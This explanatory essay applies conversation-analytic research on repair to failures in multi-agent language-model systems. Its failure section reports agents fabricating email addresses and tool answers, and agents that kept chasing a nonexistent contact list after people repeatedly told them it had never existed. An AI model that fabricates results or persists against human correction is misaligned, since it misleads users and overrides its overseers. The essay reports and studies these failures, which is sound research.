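# Other-initiated repair as a way for AI agents to correct each other's failures

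## What is other-initiated repair, and why compare AI agents with people talking?

Other-initiated repair is a routine of everyday conversation in which a listener signals trouble hearing or understanding something, and the speaker usually fixes it. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) gives an example from a taped conversation. One speaker says that Sibbie's sister had a baby boy. The other asks, "Who?" The first repeats, "Sibbie's sister." The other says, "Oh really?" and the conversation continues.

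*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared twelve languages and found the same repair system in all of them. In its terms, the announcement about the baby is the trouble source, the stretch of talk that the repair addresses. "Who?" is the repair initiator, and the repeated "Sibbie's sister" is the repair solution. The initiator and solution briefly interrupt the conversation, which then continues where it left off.

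Initiators differ in how much information they give the speaker. "Huh?" is an open request, which indicates that something went wrong but leaves the speaker to work out what. "Who?" is a restricted request, which asks the speaker to clarify which person they meant. "You mean Monday?" is a restricted offer, which proposes an answer for the speaker to confirm or reject.

Conversation analysis, which Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson founded in the late 1960s and early 1970s, studies the methods people use to understand one another when they talk. Its practitioners record natural talk and transcribe it in detail, timing silences to the tenth of a second. They use the term "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding.

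### Who signals and who fixes

Schegloff and his co-authors saw that signalling trouble and fixing it are separate jobs, and that either party can do either. They call the speaker of the trouble source "self" and anyone else "other". All four resulting combinations appear in their recordings (the spelling here is tidied).

| Who signals | Who fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A speaker says "this year, I mean this quarter". |
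| Listener | Speaker | Dan confirms that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?" and Dan retreats to "Well, he was." |
| Speaker | Listener | A speaker cannot think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts". |
| Listener | Listener | One speaker says a group was "just playing around", and the listener puts in "fooling around". |

Other-initiated repair covers the two rows in which the listener signals a problem. Usually the speaker then fixes it, as Dan does. According to Albert and de Ruiter's *Repair* (2018), the rarest of the four cases is the one where the listener also supplies the replacement. Speakers get the earliest chances to fix their own talk.

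"Self-repair" is a safer term than "self-correction" for what Dan did, because conversation analysis and machine learning use "self-correction" differently. For Schegloff and colleagues, it includes Dan's retreat, since Dan fixed his own words even though Roger prompted him. In machine learning, it means a model revising its own answer, and researchers call it "intrinsic" when the model gets no outside information about the error.

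Repair is also wider than correction. People repair things that are not wrong, and they leave some errors uncorrected. One speaker in the 1977 recordings begins to say that the bell rang, then restarts with "the doorbell rang", although "bell" was fine. A saleswoman describes one perfume as "the newest fragrances", and her customer just says "uh huh". So in the exchange about Sibbie's sister, "Who?" settles which woman the speaker meant, but it doesn't establish that she had a baby, since the exchange would have run the same way if she had not.

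Signalling trouble also doesn't guarantee a fix. In one exchange, Roger asks Ken what he thinks, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger answers "Forget it." Ken initiated a repair that nobody completed. Schegloff and colleagues describe most repairs as quick and successful, but because some fail, they distinguish initiating a repair from its outcome. The same distinction will be needed for agents, because one may challenge another and get back a worse answer or the same answer in different words.

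### Common ground

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives a psychological account of these exchanges. It starts from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and believe they share. People add to common ground together, a process called grounding. In the main example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "Yeah", and Barbara then answers "No". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first uttered it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person puts something forward, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Barbara's query belongs to the acceptance phase. That phase ends when both believe she has understood well enough for current purposes, a standard called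 the grounding criterion.

Clark and Brennan built on the 1977 work, but the two traditions disagree about what people take as a sign of understanding. In conversation analysis, as Albert and de Ruiter explain it, people carry on as long as they see no misunderstanding. Repair gets a stalled conversation moving again, but the parties may still have different ideas of what they agreed. Clark and Brennan object that speakers who only watched for signs of misunderstanding would accept a lot that they had little reason to accept. They think speakers look for positive evidence from their listeners, such as a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits the last one. The two views overlap, since a fitting next turn is also what conversation analysts mean by the talk moving on. It is still unclear how strong such a turn is as evidence of understanding, and the question becomes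 pressing when a machine writes the turn.

### Agents and the ways they pass text

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text of its own, including answers to questions. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as software that uses such a model to plan and carry out its own actions towards goals that people set. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a shorter definition from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools might be a web browser or a file system, and "in a loop" means that the model reads the result of each action before choosing the next.

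A multi-agent system puts several agents to work together. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes the usual arrangement as several instances of a model that run with separate contexts, with ordinary code coordinating them. A context consists of the instructions, earlier messages and tool output available to the model as it writes. Two agents running on the same model can therefore have different information about a job, which is why common ground is a problem for them. Identical training gives them a lot of shared background, but that background doesn't include what one of them has just found in a file.

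Agents pass text to each other in several ways, and each leaves a different amount of room for repair.

The first is a shared transcript that every agent can read. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, a 2025 paper, describes a system in which agents communicate only by reading and writing in one public space. One agent looks for contradictions among the messages and names the agents involved, who then discuss them and each write a new message. This is very close to other-initiated self-repair, except that a specialist agent does the signalling. A looser version is the AI Village, a public experiment run by the research group AI Digest. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes agents there that have a shared goal, their own computers and memory files, and a group chat, email and shared documents.

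A handoff is a message in which one agent passes work or information to another. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to know about an order. A second agent reads the full order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The support agent avoids the clutter of the full history but cannot see what the summary left out. If the summary is puzzling, the support agent can ask again, but in the sample code the lookup agent finishes once it returns its summary, so a second call would start a new instance with no memory of the first. Anthropic compares a chain of such handoffs to the children's game of telephone, with some fidelity lost at each step.

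The third arrangement is the debate round. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise, perhaps several times. Some designs pass on the full exchange. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that others replace it with a summary to reduce cost and keep the context short, sometimes using a separate agent to summarise each round. Here too, a summary can remove the words that another model would have queried.

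"Debate" has a second meaning in AI research. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) describes a framework in which one model argues for a position, another argues against it, and a third, the judge, decides when to stop and who is right. This resembles a courtroom more than a conversation. The kind of debate relevant to repair is one in which models exchange answers and may revise them.

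Agents can also inform each other without addressing anyone. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes explicit messages from implicit communication, in which an agent draws conclusions from what others have done or from the state of their shared environment. For example, a new file in a shared folder can inform an agent as a message would, but if the file is unclear, it is hard for the agent to ask for clarification.

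### Incoherence, hallucination and drift

Three kinds of failure recur when agents work together.

Incoherence means that parts of the work do not fit together, whether one agent or a group produced them. Anthropic describes software teams in which one agent writes a feature and another writes its tests. The tester does not know why the first agent made its choices, so it may well test for behaviour that the first agent deliberately left out. Each piece can look sensible on its own even though the two conflict.

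Hallucination is fluent, confident output with no basis in the facts or in anything the model has read. Over two weeks in the AI Village, a group of Claude models from 2025 tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, they had made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person.

Drift is the gradual departure of an exchange from its task, its facts, its roles or its agreed meanings. In November 2025 the Village's agents received the goal of starting a Substack newsletter and joining the blogosphere. They set up the newsletters. Their attention to the second half of the goal was, in the words of *The Best Lack All Conviction*, "spottier". It is a mild case, and typical in that no single message marks the point where the agents left the task. (Some authors use "answer drift" for a narrower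 thing, a group's answer shifting from one debate round to the next.)

One of these failures can lead to another. Gradient Institute recounts an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and they all stopped their other work to try to recover it. They kept trying even though people told them repeatedly that there had never been a list.

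A conversation analyst would look first at the moment when the second agent received a request about a list it could not have seen. A person would naturally ask "Which list?" at that point. The question might have led the sender to notice that there was no list to point to, or the sender might have invented more detail. The agent made a file instead, and after that the mistake no longer looked like a claim someone had made. Repair does not always work, however, since people later said plainly that something was wrong and it did not help.

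### Why the comparison might hold

Agents do much of their joint work in ordinary language, as people do, with authors, readers and turns. Each part of a repair therefore has an obvious counterpart: a message causes trouble, another agent queries it, and the author answers. Repair does not depend on voices and faces either. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) traces the same steps, from trouble source through initiation to completion, in the written threads of an online forum, where people start many repairs and often leave them unfinished.

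Schegloff and colleagues called repair the "self-righting mechanism" of language in social life, reasoning that any system of interlocking rules produces its own troubles and needs its own way of dealing with them. Dingemanse and Enfield (2024), in *Interactive repair and the foundations of language*, credit repair with much of the robustness of human language and describe it as a system that "enables collective computation". A bolder argument for comparing agents with people is that, if this is true of any group that communicates in language, not only of people, then teams of agents with working repair should recover from mistakes that cause teams without it to fail.

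There are also serious reasons to doubt the comparison. A person asked "Who?" knows whom she meant, but an agent asked the same question relies on the text in its context, and a different instance may have written the unclear words. People reasonably take a fitting reply as a sign of understanding, but it may be much weaker evidence from a language model, which will reply fluently to nearly anything. And since human repair is mostly about what somebody meant, two agents could complete a repair and still leave a false statement uncorrected.

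Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that discussion among agents can repair individual mistakes but can also amplify them. To be useful here, the theory of how people repair their talk should predict which will happen from observable features of the exchange, such as who signals the trouble, how precisely they locate it, and whether the agent that made the mistake gets to fix it. The rival explanation is that the shape of the exchange matters little, and that groups recover when some agent has the right evidence or is capable enough to see the mistake. If that explanation predicts recovery just as well, conversation analysis offers a good vocabulary for describing what agents do but little guidance on when they will get it right.

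## How do people signal and fix trouble in conversation?

When talk goes wrong, the speaker and the listener get chances to deal with it in a set order, starting with the speaker. Schegloff and colleagues found this order by noting where people begin repairs in their recordings. Nearly all repairs begin at one of four places, all within three turns.

A speaker's wrong word can be corrected at any of four points. The speaker may catch it mid-turn, as in "what are you so ha-, er, unhappy about". The speaker may also catch it in what conversation analysts call the transition space, the brief interval after the turn could have ended and before anyone else begins. One speaker says that people "won't feel obligated to sell" and then adds "to buy". In the next turn, the listener can question the word. When someone complains of being stopped from selling cigarettes, a listener asks "From selling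 cigarettes?" and the speaker says "From buying cigarettes." The speaker has a last chance in the turn after the listener's. Someone asks if an event will be at "your house", hears "Yeah", and then changes it to "your apartment".

People use all four places for other kinds of trouble too, such as confusion about who somebody is or which of several people a speaker is addressing. The places thus give people successive chances to fix the same problem. In an unpublished manuscript from about 1971 or 1972, Sacks and Schegloff had already noted that most repairs begin in the turn that contains the trouble, fewer in the next, and fewest in the turn after that. The limits of this space are not absolute. Conversation analysts later found listeners who raised a problem after the next turn had passed, and Ekberg, in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, examines a rare case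 in which the parties left the trouble unresolved within the three turns and came back to it afterwards.

### What "preference" means

The title of the 1977 paper refers to a "preference" for self-correction. In the paper, the word describes how turns and sequences run, and explicitly not the motives of the people talking. A speaker who hates admitting mistakes gets the same early chances to correct them as one who admits them gladly. Albert and de Ruiter explain that the structure of turn-taking tends to produce one solution more often than another, whatever anybody likes or dislikes.

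Speakers get two chances to repair their own talk before the listener gets one. They begin most repairs in those two places and usually finish them on the spot, so the listener has nothing to raise. This alone would make self-repair the most common kind. But Schegloff and colleagues also see a preference for self-repair, because speakers do most of the fixing even when a listener starts the repair and could easily have done it.

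Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks support all this with transcripts but give no counts. They base their claim that self-correction is "vastly more common" than other-correction on what they call casual inspection. The claim is plausible, and later work has not overturned it, but their 1977 paper is much better evidence for how repairs proceed than for how often each kind occurs.

The structural reading also makes the theory easier to apply to agents. A designer can decide when each agent speaks and whose work it may edit without assuming that any agent minds being corrected.

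### Why listeners wait

Three children are playing water tag. Steven has to count to ten, and after "six" he says "eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he reaches ten before asking, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Steven repeats the faulty sequence. Nancy then asks just "Eleven?", and he says "Seven, eight, nine, ten." Susan says, "That's better", and the game goes on.

The girls evidently knew the right number as soon as Steven missed it. Schegloff and colleagues take such delays as evidence that listeners hold back to let the speaker finish and perhaps notice the problem. Listeners rarely interrupt a speaker to begin a repair, though speakers often interrupt themselves to do so.

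Listeners often wait a little longer still, leaving a gap after the turn has ended. People usually keep gaps between turns short, so ordinary turn-taking does not explain this one. Some speakers use the gap to correct themselves before the listener says anything. One says that a store "has terra cotta floors", pauses, and goes on, "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo."

Albert and de Ruiter report Kobin Kendrick's measurements of this delay. People normally start the next turn within 100 to 300 milliseconds, and turns that initiate repair come 400 to 600 milliseconds later. Some of the extra time may simply be what a listener needs to notice that they have not understood, and perhaps to solve the problem alone. Kendrick also found that outright corrections often come without the long delay, although the 1977 account would lead one to expect the most hesitation there. Albert and de Ruiter suggest that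 people correct quickly when they treat the talk as plainly wrong, and hesitate over problems that are delicate or unclear.

### Pointing at the trouble and leaving the fix

Speakers who repair their own turns usually locate the trouble and replace it at the same time. Ken's cut-off "ha-" signals that a repair is coming, and "unhappy" both identifies the wrong word and supplies the right one. When a listener starts the repair, the listener uses a whole turn to locate the trouble, and the speaker fixes it in the next turn.

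A listener may prompt a speaker to fix an error even when the listener knows the correction. When Ken mentions "that waiter over there", Al says "Wait-er?" Ken says "Waitress, sorry", and Al tells him that's better. In another exchange, a speaker says it is about three o'clock. The listener asks what time it is, and the speaker answers "Three, isn't it?" The listener says "I thought it was earlier", and the speaker replies "Oh, two. Sorry."

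The speaker can also stand by the original words. In a recorded radio phone-in, a caller queries the host's words by asking "As a teacher?", and the host answers "Yes." The speaker can therefore properly respond to a repair initiator by either changing the words or confirming them. An agent that took every such query as a sign of error would misread it.

Schegloff and colleagues rank repair initiators by how precisely they locate the trouble, from "Huh?" as the weakest, through "Who?" and partial repeats, to "You mean...?" as the strongest. People sometimes abandon a weaker initiator halfway to use a stronger one. One listener, told that a visit will last until Monday, starts a partial repeat, "Til-", then switches to "oh, you mean like a week from tomorrow". People also climb the scale when an answer does not satisfy them, narrowing down the trouble with each attempt. When a speaker mentions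 a cousin who "teaches there", the listener asks "Where?" and is told "Columbia". The listener tries "Columbia?", gets only an "uh huh", and then asks "You mean Manhattan?" That question reveals a confusion between a university and a town.

### Why people seldom correct each other outright

Other-initiated repair exists to clear obstacles to the next turn. A listener who hears a wrong word but knows the right one has understood well enough to answer, so there is no obstacle. According to Schegloff and colleagues, the listener should therefore answer without correcting the word, and usually does.

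So someone who does stop to correct another speaker seems to be doing more than clearing up a misunderstanding, and speakers often hear the correction as disagreement. The same reasoning explains why corrections tend to be hedged, since only a listener who is unsure has a reason to hold up the conversation. For example, when Ben tells the others to listen to the pigeons, Bill says, "Quail, I think." Ben says "Oh yeh?", waits a second and a half, and decides, "No that's not quail, that's a pigeon." When another speaker calls single beds "awfully thin", Ellen asks, "You mean narrow?", and the speaker adopts her word. Other corrections are jokes.

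Blunt corrections do occur, and many come just after someone has offered a guess. In one example, a speaker describes a morning difficulty in the bathroom and hints at a remedy. The listener guesses a laxative at night, and the speaker replies, "No, suppositories." The speaker can be blunt because the listener asked, and because speakers are the authority on what they meant. People may also correct a storyteller to join in as a second teller.

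The 1977 paper makes one exception, for people who are still learning. Parents seem to correct children fairly freely, and the paper suggests that the same may hold for novices of any age, though it cautions that only a limited amount of recorded material was examined. It describes such correction as temporary, used until learners can monitor and correct their own talk. Leaving a correction to whoever made the error assumes that they can make it. If a language model cannot, then the way parents correct children is a better guide to how agents should treat it than conversation between friends.

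Counting only outright corrections may also underestimate how often people correct each other. Albert and de Ruiter describe Gail Jefferson's work on what she called embedded correction, in which one person's word replaces another's without anyone initiating a repair. In one example, a customer says "wales", the salesman says "threads" in his reply, and the customer switches to "threads" without either of them mentioning it.

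### When the reply gives the misunderstanding away

Repair depends on someone noticing the trouble, but listeners often misunderstand without realizing it. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) explains how people catch these misunderstandings.

His starting point is that a reply shows how the listener understood the previous turn. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows that they thought the speaker had finished, that they heard a question about how they were, and that they judged a short answer to be enough. The first speaker can compare this understanding with what they meant, even though people do not set out to display it.

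In what Schegloff calls third-position repair, a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the other person's reply has revealed. For example, in a civil defence headquarters, Annie, the press officer, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open, meaning roads. He thinks she means shelters and starts pointing: "Most of 'em. This, this..." She stops him and explains that she means roads. He says "Oh!" and, eight seconds later, begins on the roads. Annie's question is in first position, the engineer's mistaken answer in second, and her repair in third. The engineer thought he had understood, so he never signalled any trouble, and Annie both started and completed the repair.

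Third-position repairs have up to four parts, which nearly always come in the same order. The speaker begins with something like "No", accepts the other person's response if it was an apology or excuse, rejects the mistaken understanding ("I'm not criticizing"), and then redoes the original turn, typically starting with "I mean". Speakers who leave out an early part sometimes break off to put it in and then start the last part again. The opening comes first because it alerts the listener, and the redone turn comes last so that the listener can give a new response to it.

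Speakers rarely just repeat themselves at this point. More often they draw a contrast, reword the turn, give specific examples of what they meant, or explain. During a hurricane, the director at the same headquarters asked the engineer about the weather and got wind speeds and an "anticipated duration". The director asked again, adding "is it raining? windy? or what?" Repetition can fix a mishearing, but the engineer had heard the first question and misunderstood what the director wanted to know.

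A repair is in "third position" if it follows a turn that visibly responds to the misunderstood one, even if the repair is not the third turn. For example, a fire dispatcher asked a caller for the house number, and the caller answered "No phone." The dispatcher said "Sir?", the caller said "No phone at all", and only then did the dispatcher say that he meant the *house* number. In a radio phone-in, a teenager said that suburban children "rob". A page and a half later in the transcript, the host spoke of a child robbing a store, and only then did the teenager explain that he had meant school vandalism.

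If the speaker also misses the problem, the listener occasionally catches it one step later. For example, Marty asks Loes, who keeps the office supplies, if she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. He asks if she has one that hangs on the wall, and she realises what he meant and says, "Oh, you want one." Schegloff found only a handful of these fourth-position repairs. He thinks they are scarce because people catch almost all problems earlier. But a misunderstanding that nobody notices leaves no repair for an analyst to find, so the scarcity of these repairs alone is not enough to tell how many misunderstandings go uncorrected.

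Schegloff thought that people's shared understanding consisted of this process. He recalls that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had rejected the idea that people share knowledge in the way that two early computers might hold identical contents in memory. Garfinkel had found that people explained even very simple sentences differently. Two copies of one language model come much closer to identical memories than two people do, but each still has to find out how the other understood a particular message. Third-position repair also requires the sender to see the reply, so an agent that shuts down after handing over its summary can't do it.

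### The same system in twelve languages

Most of this early work used recordings of English. Dingemanse and colleagues tested whether other-initiated repair works the same way across languages. They filmed relaxed conversation among families and friends in twelve languages from eight language families on five continents, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu in Ghana, Yélî Dnye in Island Melanesia and Argentine Sign Language. They took ten-minute segments from as many conversations as they could, developed a common coding scheme and checked that their coders agreed. Their statistical models accounted for historical links between the languages.

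The 48.5 hours of talk contained 2,053 cases of other-initiated repair, or one about every 1.4 minutes. After one repair initiation, the next nearly always came within five minutes. Open requests, restricted requests and restricted offers made up about 92 per cent of cases on average across the languages, and most of the rest combined these types. Almost half of all repair initiations repeated part or all of the trouble source.

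People tended to use the most specific initiator they could. The researchers call this the specificity principle, and they tested it by checking what made open requests such as "Huh?" more or less likely. The percentages below are estimates from their model.

| Circumstances | Chance that the initiator is an open request |
|---|---|
| No special difficulty | 39% |
| Noise during the trouble source | 78% |
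| Overlapping talk | 76% |
| Listener busy with something else | 76% |
| Trouble source is relatively long | 31% |
| Other talk came in between | 16% |
| Trouble source is an answer to a question | 9% |

A listener who misses most of a sentence because of noise cannot say which part they missed, so they can do little but ask "Huh?" But someone waiting for the answer to a question knows roughly what to expect and can ask about the one part they missed. When noise, overlap and distraction were all present, the chance of an open request like "Huh?" approached 100 per cent in every language studied.

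Listeners across the sample also moved from weaker to stronger initiators, as Schegloff and colleagues had seen in English. When a listener tried again after a failed first attempt, the chance of an open request dropped to about 17 per cent if that attempt had been open, and to about 20 per cent if it had been restricted.

The other two principles concern effort, which the researchers measured as length in written characters. Under the conservation principle, a repair takes up little more talk than the trouble it fixes. A repair has two turns, but the repairs in the study were about as long as the single turn that caused the trouble. They were 1.7 times as long as randomly chosen turns. Repairs stay short because people redo only what they need to. "Huh?" is very short but usually gets a full repetition, while "Who?" gets a name and "You mean Monday?" gets a "yeah".

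The division of labour principle describes how the two people share the work of repair. Open requests averaged under four characters, restricted requests about ten and restricted offers thirteen, and the speaker's share of the work shrank as the requests got longer. Dingemanse and colleagues see altruism in this, since a selfish listener could say "Huh?" every time and let the speaker do the work. The data don't require that interpretation, because a precise question also helps the person asking it, who gets the missing piece sooner and is less likely to hear the wrong part repeated. Character counts also don't measure mental effort, and friends chatting at home have good reason to cooperate.

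The efficiency is hard to dispute, though, and it suggests that an agent that names the doubtful figure or step should get a shorter, more targeted repair from its peer than one that asks for a general recheck.

### Why waiting for trouble is usually cheap

Albert and de Ruiter point out that this system saves a lot of work. Because people carry on until a problem arises, they do not have to foresee every possible misunderstanding before they speak or check after each turn that the other person has understood.

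Rough arithmetic shows when repairing trouble takes less talk than preventing it. Let *p* be the share of turns that run into trouble, *r* the length of a repair and *c* the extra talk needed to prevent trouble in a turn, with both lengths measured in average turns. Repairing as needed adds *p* × *r* per turn, and taking precautions adds *c*. The conservation finding puts *r* near 1, so if one turn in thirty went wrong, repair would add about 3 per cent to the talk. Precautions would be worth taking only if they added less than that.

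This assumes that somebody notices every problem. If people notice only a share *d* of them, and each missed problem wastes an amount of work *L*, then the average extra work per turn from waiting is *p* × (*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*). If one turn in thirty still causes trouble, people catch nine problems in ten, and a missed one wastes fifty turns of work, the extra work rises from 3 per cent to about 20 per cent. Keeping it low therefore depends heavily on detection, especially when missed problems waste a lot of work.

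Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, approaches the subject through information theory. Claude Shannon defined the uncertainty that remains about a message *X* once a signal *Y* has arrived as

H(X | Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x | y).

If a listener caught everything in the news about the baby except whose sister had it, and four people were equally likely, the remaining uncertainty would be 2 bits. The listener can ask for just those 2 bits with "Who?" instead of asking for the whole message again with "Huh?"

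But Shannon's measure concerns signals. Abbaschian notes that two people can receive the same words perfectly and still give them different meanings, because each interprets them with private assumptions that may diverge. The engineer who pointed at shelters had received all of Annie's words. Abbaschian therefore defines misunderstanding as a gap between the intended and the reconstructed meaning that is large enough to matter. In Abbaschian's model, communication is a chain of eight steps, and such a gap may open or grow at any of them.

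Abbaschian's main concern is detection. He argues that people misunderstand each other no more than they used to but catch fewer of their misunderstandings, because each step away from face-to-face talk removes something that repair relies on. In the terms used above, he claims that *d* is falling. He bases this on work in several fields and does not measure it.

### What survives in text

People in written chat, like AI agents, have only the sequence of turns to work with. They cannot see a puzzled face or reliably interpret a pause, since a silent partner may be confused, typing, or doing something else. Written chat also lacks noise and overlapping speech, the most common reasons for saying "Huh?" in spoken conversation.

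*Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines text chats in which people help each other with problems in Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The same kinds of repair appear in these chats. A helper types "manf. drivers?", the other person replies that he is not familiar with those, and the helper explains that he meant drivers from the manufacturer's website. Third-position repair also appears. After a helper recommends a program called nmap, the person with the problem asks "how about nmap?" The helper takes this as a suggestion and answers, "yeah, i said nmap". The other person replies, "I mean how do I use nmap to find that out?"

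The researchers took 200 two-person conversations, deliberately including many long ones. Three computer science students graded how far each conversation got towards solving the problem and marked friction, the paper's term for places where the talk stumbled because the two people had assumed different things. Friction appeared in 64 per cent of the conversations that made no progress, 64 per cent of those that made some, and 53 per cent of those that succeeded. In 70 of the conversations, two of the researchers also marked explicit requests for repair and noted which went unanswered. In conversations with no progress, 11 of 36 requests (31 per cent) got no answer, compared with 17 of 75 (23 per cent) in those that made some progress or succeeded.

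Sarkar and colleagues conclude that reaching a goal requires both people to work at understanding each other. Their figures support this only slightly. With so few requests, a difference of eight percentage points could easily be chance, and friction was just as common in conversations that made some progress as in those that made none. The annotators also agreed only moderately on how successful a conversation was, and often disagreed about where friction began and ended. A lack of progress could also cause the lack of effort, rather than result from it, if helpers stop answering once a problem looks hopeless.

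People in the failed conversations asked for repair about as often as people in the others, roughly 1.7 times per conversation against 1.5. A lack of repair requests therefore does not explain the failures.

People may keep quieter when they think they are talking to a machine. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had volunteers converse with a chatbot called Cleverbot. Some read its replies on a screen. Others sat opposite a person who wore a hidden earpiece and spoke the chatbot's words aloud. Within each arrangement, the experimenters told some volunteers beforehand that the words came from a program and did not tell the rest. Volunteers were less likely to initiate repair when they read the replies on a screen, and also when they knew that a machine had produced them. (The university's plain-language account, LSE's *Altercations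 with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, says that the human body made no difference, which contradicts the article's own abstract.)

The experiment does not isolate the effect of text, because the volunteers who read from a screen had no voice to hear, no face to see and no other person with them. The result for volunteers who knew they were talking to a machine also has more than one explanation. Corti (2015) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, that people make the effort to repair when they believe that the other party has a point of view and attention they can direct. But volunteers who knew they were talking to Cleverbot may have judged that it would not give a sensible answer if they asked what it meant. If so, they were saving effort, as people do when they choose between "Huh?" and "Who?", and they would ask more often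 if the machine could answer.

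## Which failures can repair catch, and which does it miss?

Repair helps people understand one another, but it does not check whether what they understand is true. Schegloff and colleagues concluded that any stretch of talk can become a trouble source, whether or not it contains an error, and plain mistakes like "the newest fragrances" can go unrepaired.

Suppose two agents are calculating freight charges from a supplier's file. Both assume the weights are in kilograms, but the supplier recorded them in pounds. The first agent writes, "Multiply gross_weight by the rate per kilo", and the second writes code that does that. The first reads the code and finds what it asked for. The agents have understood each other, but every charge is about 2.2 times the correct amount. Even if the second agent had asked, "You mean the weight in kilograms?", the first would have said yes, and neither would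 have discovered the error.

Now suppose the script has two variables, gross_weight and net_weight, and the first agent writes "multiply weight by the rate". The second asks "Which one?", is told "gross", and carries on. The question works because the first agent knows the answer. But neither agent knows that the weights are in pounds, so to catch that error one of them would have to look outside the conversation, perhaps at the supplier's documentation.

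If only one agent had assumed that the weights were in kilograms, the other might have questioned the phrase "per kilo". When both make the same false assumption, the phrase gives neither a reason to ask, and language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. All 15 were rarely wrong together, since at least one answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a pair of agents is much less likely to include one with the right answer.

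### Which failures leave a visible sign

Abbaschian's definition of misunderstanding, as a gap in meaning large enough to matter, separates the two freight examples. With *M* for the intended meaning, *M̂* for the reconstructed one and *d* for the distance between them, a misunderstanding occurs when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest difference that would lead the listener to act or conclude differently. When both agents think of kilograms, *M* and *M̂* are the same, so there is no misunderstanding, however wrong the charges are. Abbaschian also excludes disagreement, in which the listener understands a message and rejects it, and most deception.

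He draws on nine fields of research to identify eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding. Eight mainly create a gap in meaning, two mainly widen one, and the last, repair failure, keeps a gap from being noticed or closed. A misunderstanding may therefore go undetected, be detected but not resolved, or be detected and resolved. The size of the gap does not determine which of these happens, because a large gap may produce obvious inconsistencies, while a small one with serious consequences can leave a conversation looking normal.

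Abbaschian's coding manual lists what an analyst should look for in each case. An agent can use only what it sees when a message arrives, so the table below regroups nine of his mechanisms by what is visible at that point. It also adds shared false beliefs. The grouping is an inference from his descriptions.

| What goes wrong | What the recipient sees | Who could start a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Text is garbled or an attachment is missing (channel distortion) | A gap or nonsense | The recipient |
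| The author has not decided what they want (intent underspecification) | A vague request | The recipient, though the author may have no answer yet |
| The message assumes something the recipient does not believe (presupposition mismatch) | A phrase such as "the list", with no list in sight | The recipient, unless they go along with the assumption |
| The words fit two meanings or two things (encoding ambiguity, referential misalignment) | Often nothing, if one reading comes to mind first | The recipient if they notice both readings, otherwise the author on seeing the reply |
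| The recipient misses a hint or mistakes a request for a question (pragmatic inference failure, illocutionary force mismatch) | Nothing | The author on seeing the reply |
| One party wrongly assumes shared knowledge or ignores the other's viewpoint (common-ground overestimation, perspective-taking failure) | Usually nothing | The author on seeing the reply |
| Both believe the same false thing | Nothing | Neither, without outside evidence |

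The recipient of a message may not notice that it is ambiguous. In fog at Tenerife in 1977, an airline captain radioed that his aircraft was now at takeoff. He meant that it had started its run, but the controller thought he was reporting its position. In Abbaschian's analysis, the conversation then continued without settling which meaning the controller had understood. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died.

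Experiments with faulty tools show that agents also depend on visible signs of error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes faults that show the agent an error message, such as a timeout, from faults that return a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent. In an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents flagged explicit errors in 91 per cent of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59 per cent. *AgentCheck* (2026) likewise found, across five agent configurations, that silent faults in data were a bigger weakness than crashes.

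An incomplete result may be worse than none. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents tended to report failure honestly when a tool flatly refused a request, but made up answers in as many as 38 per cent of runs when a tool returned partial data. Tools cannot clarify their output as another agent could, but the experiments suggest that agents will often fail to ask about a message that looks complete.

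### Five predictions

Conversation analysts developed their account of repair for people, so the five predictions about agents below are inferences from it. Each prediction comes with a result that would count against that prediction.

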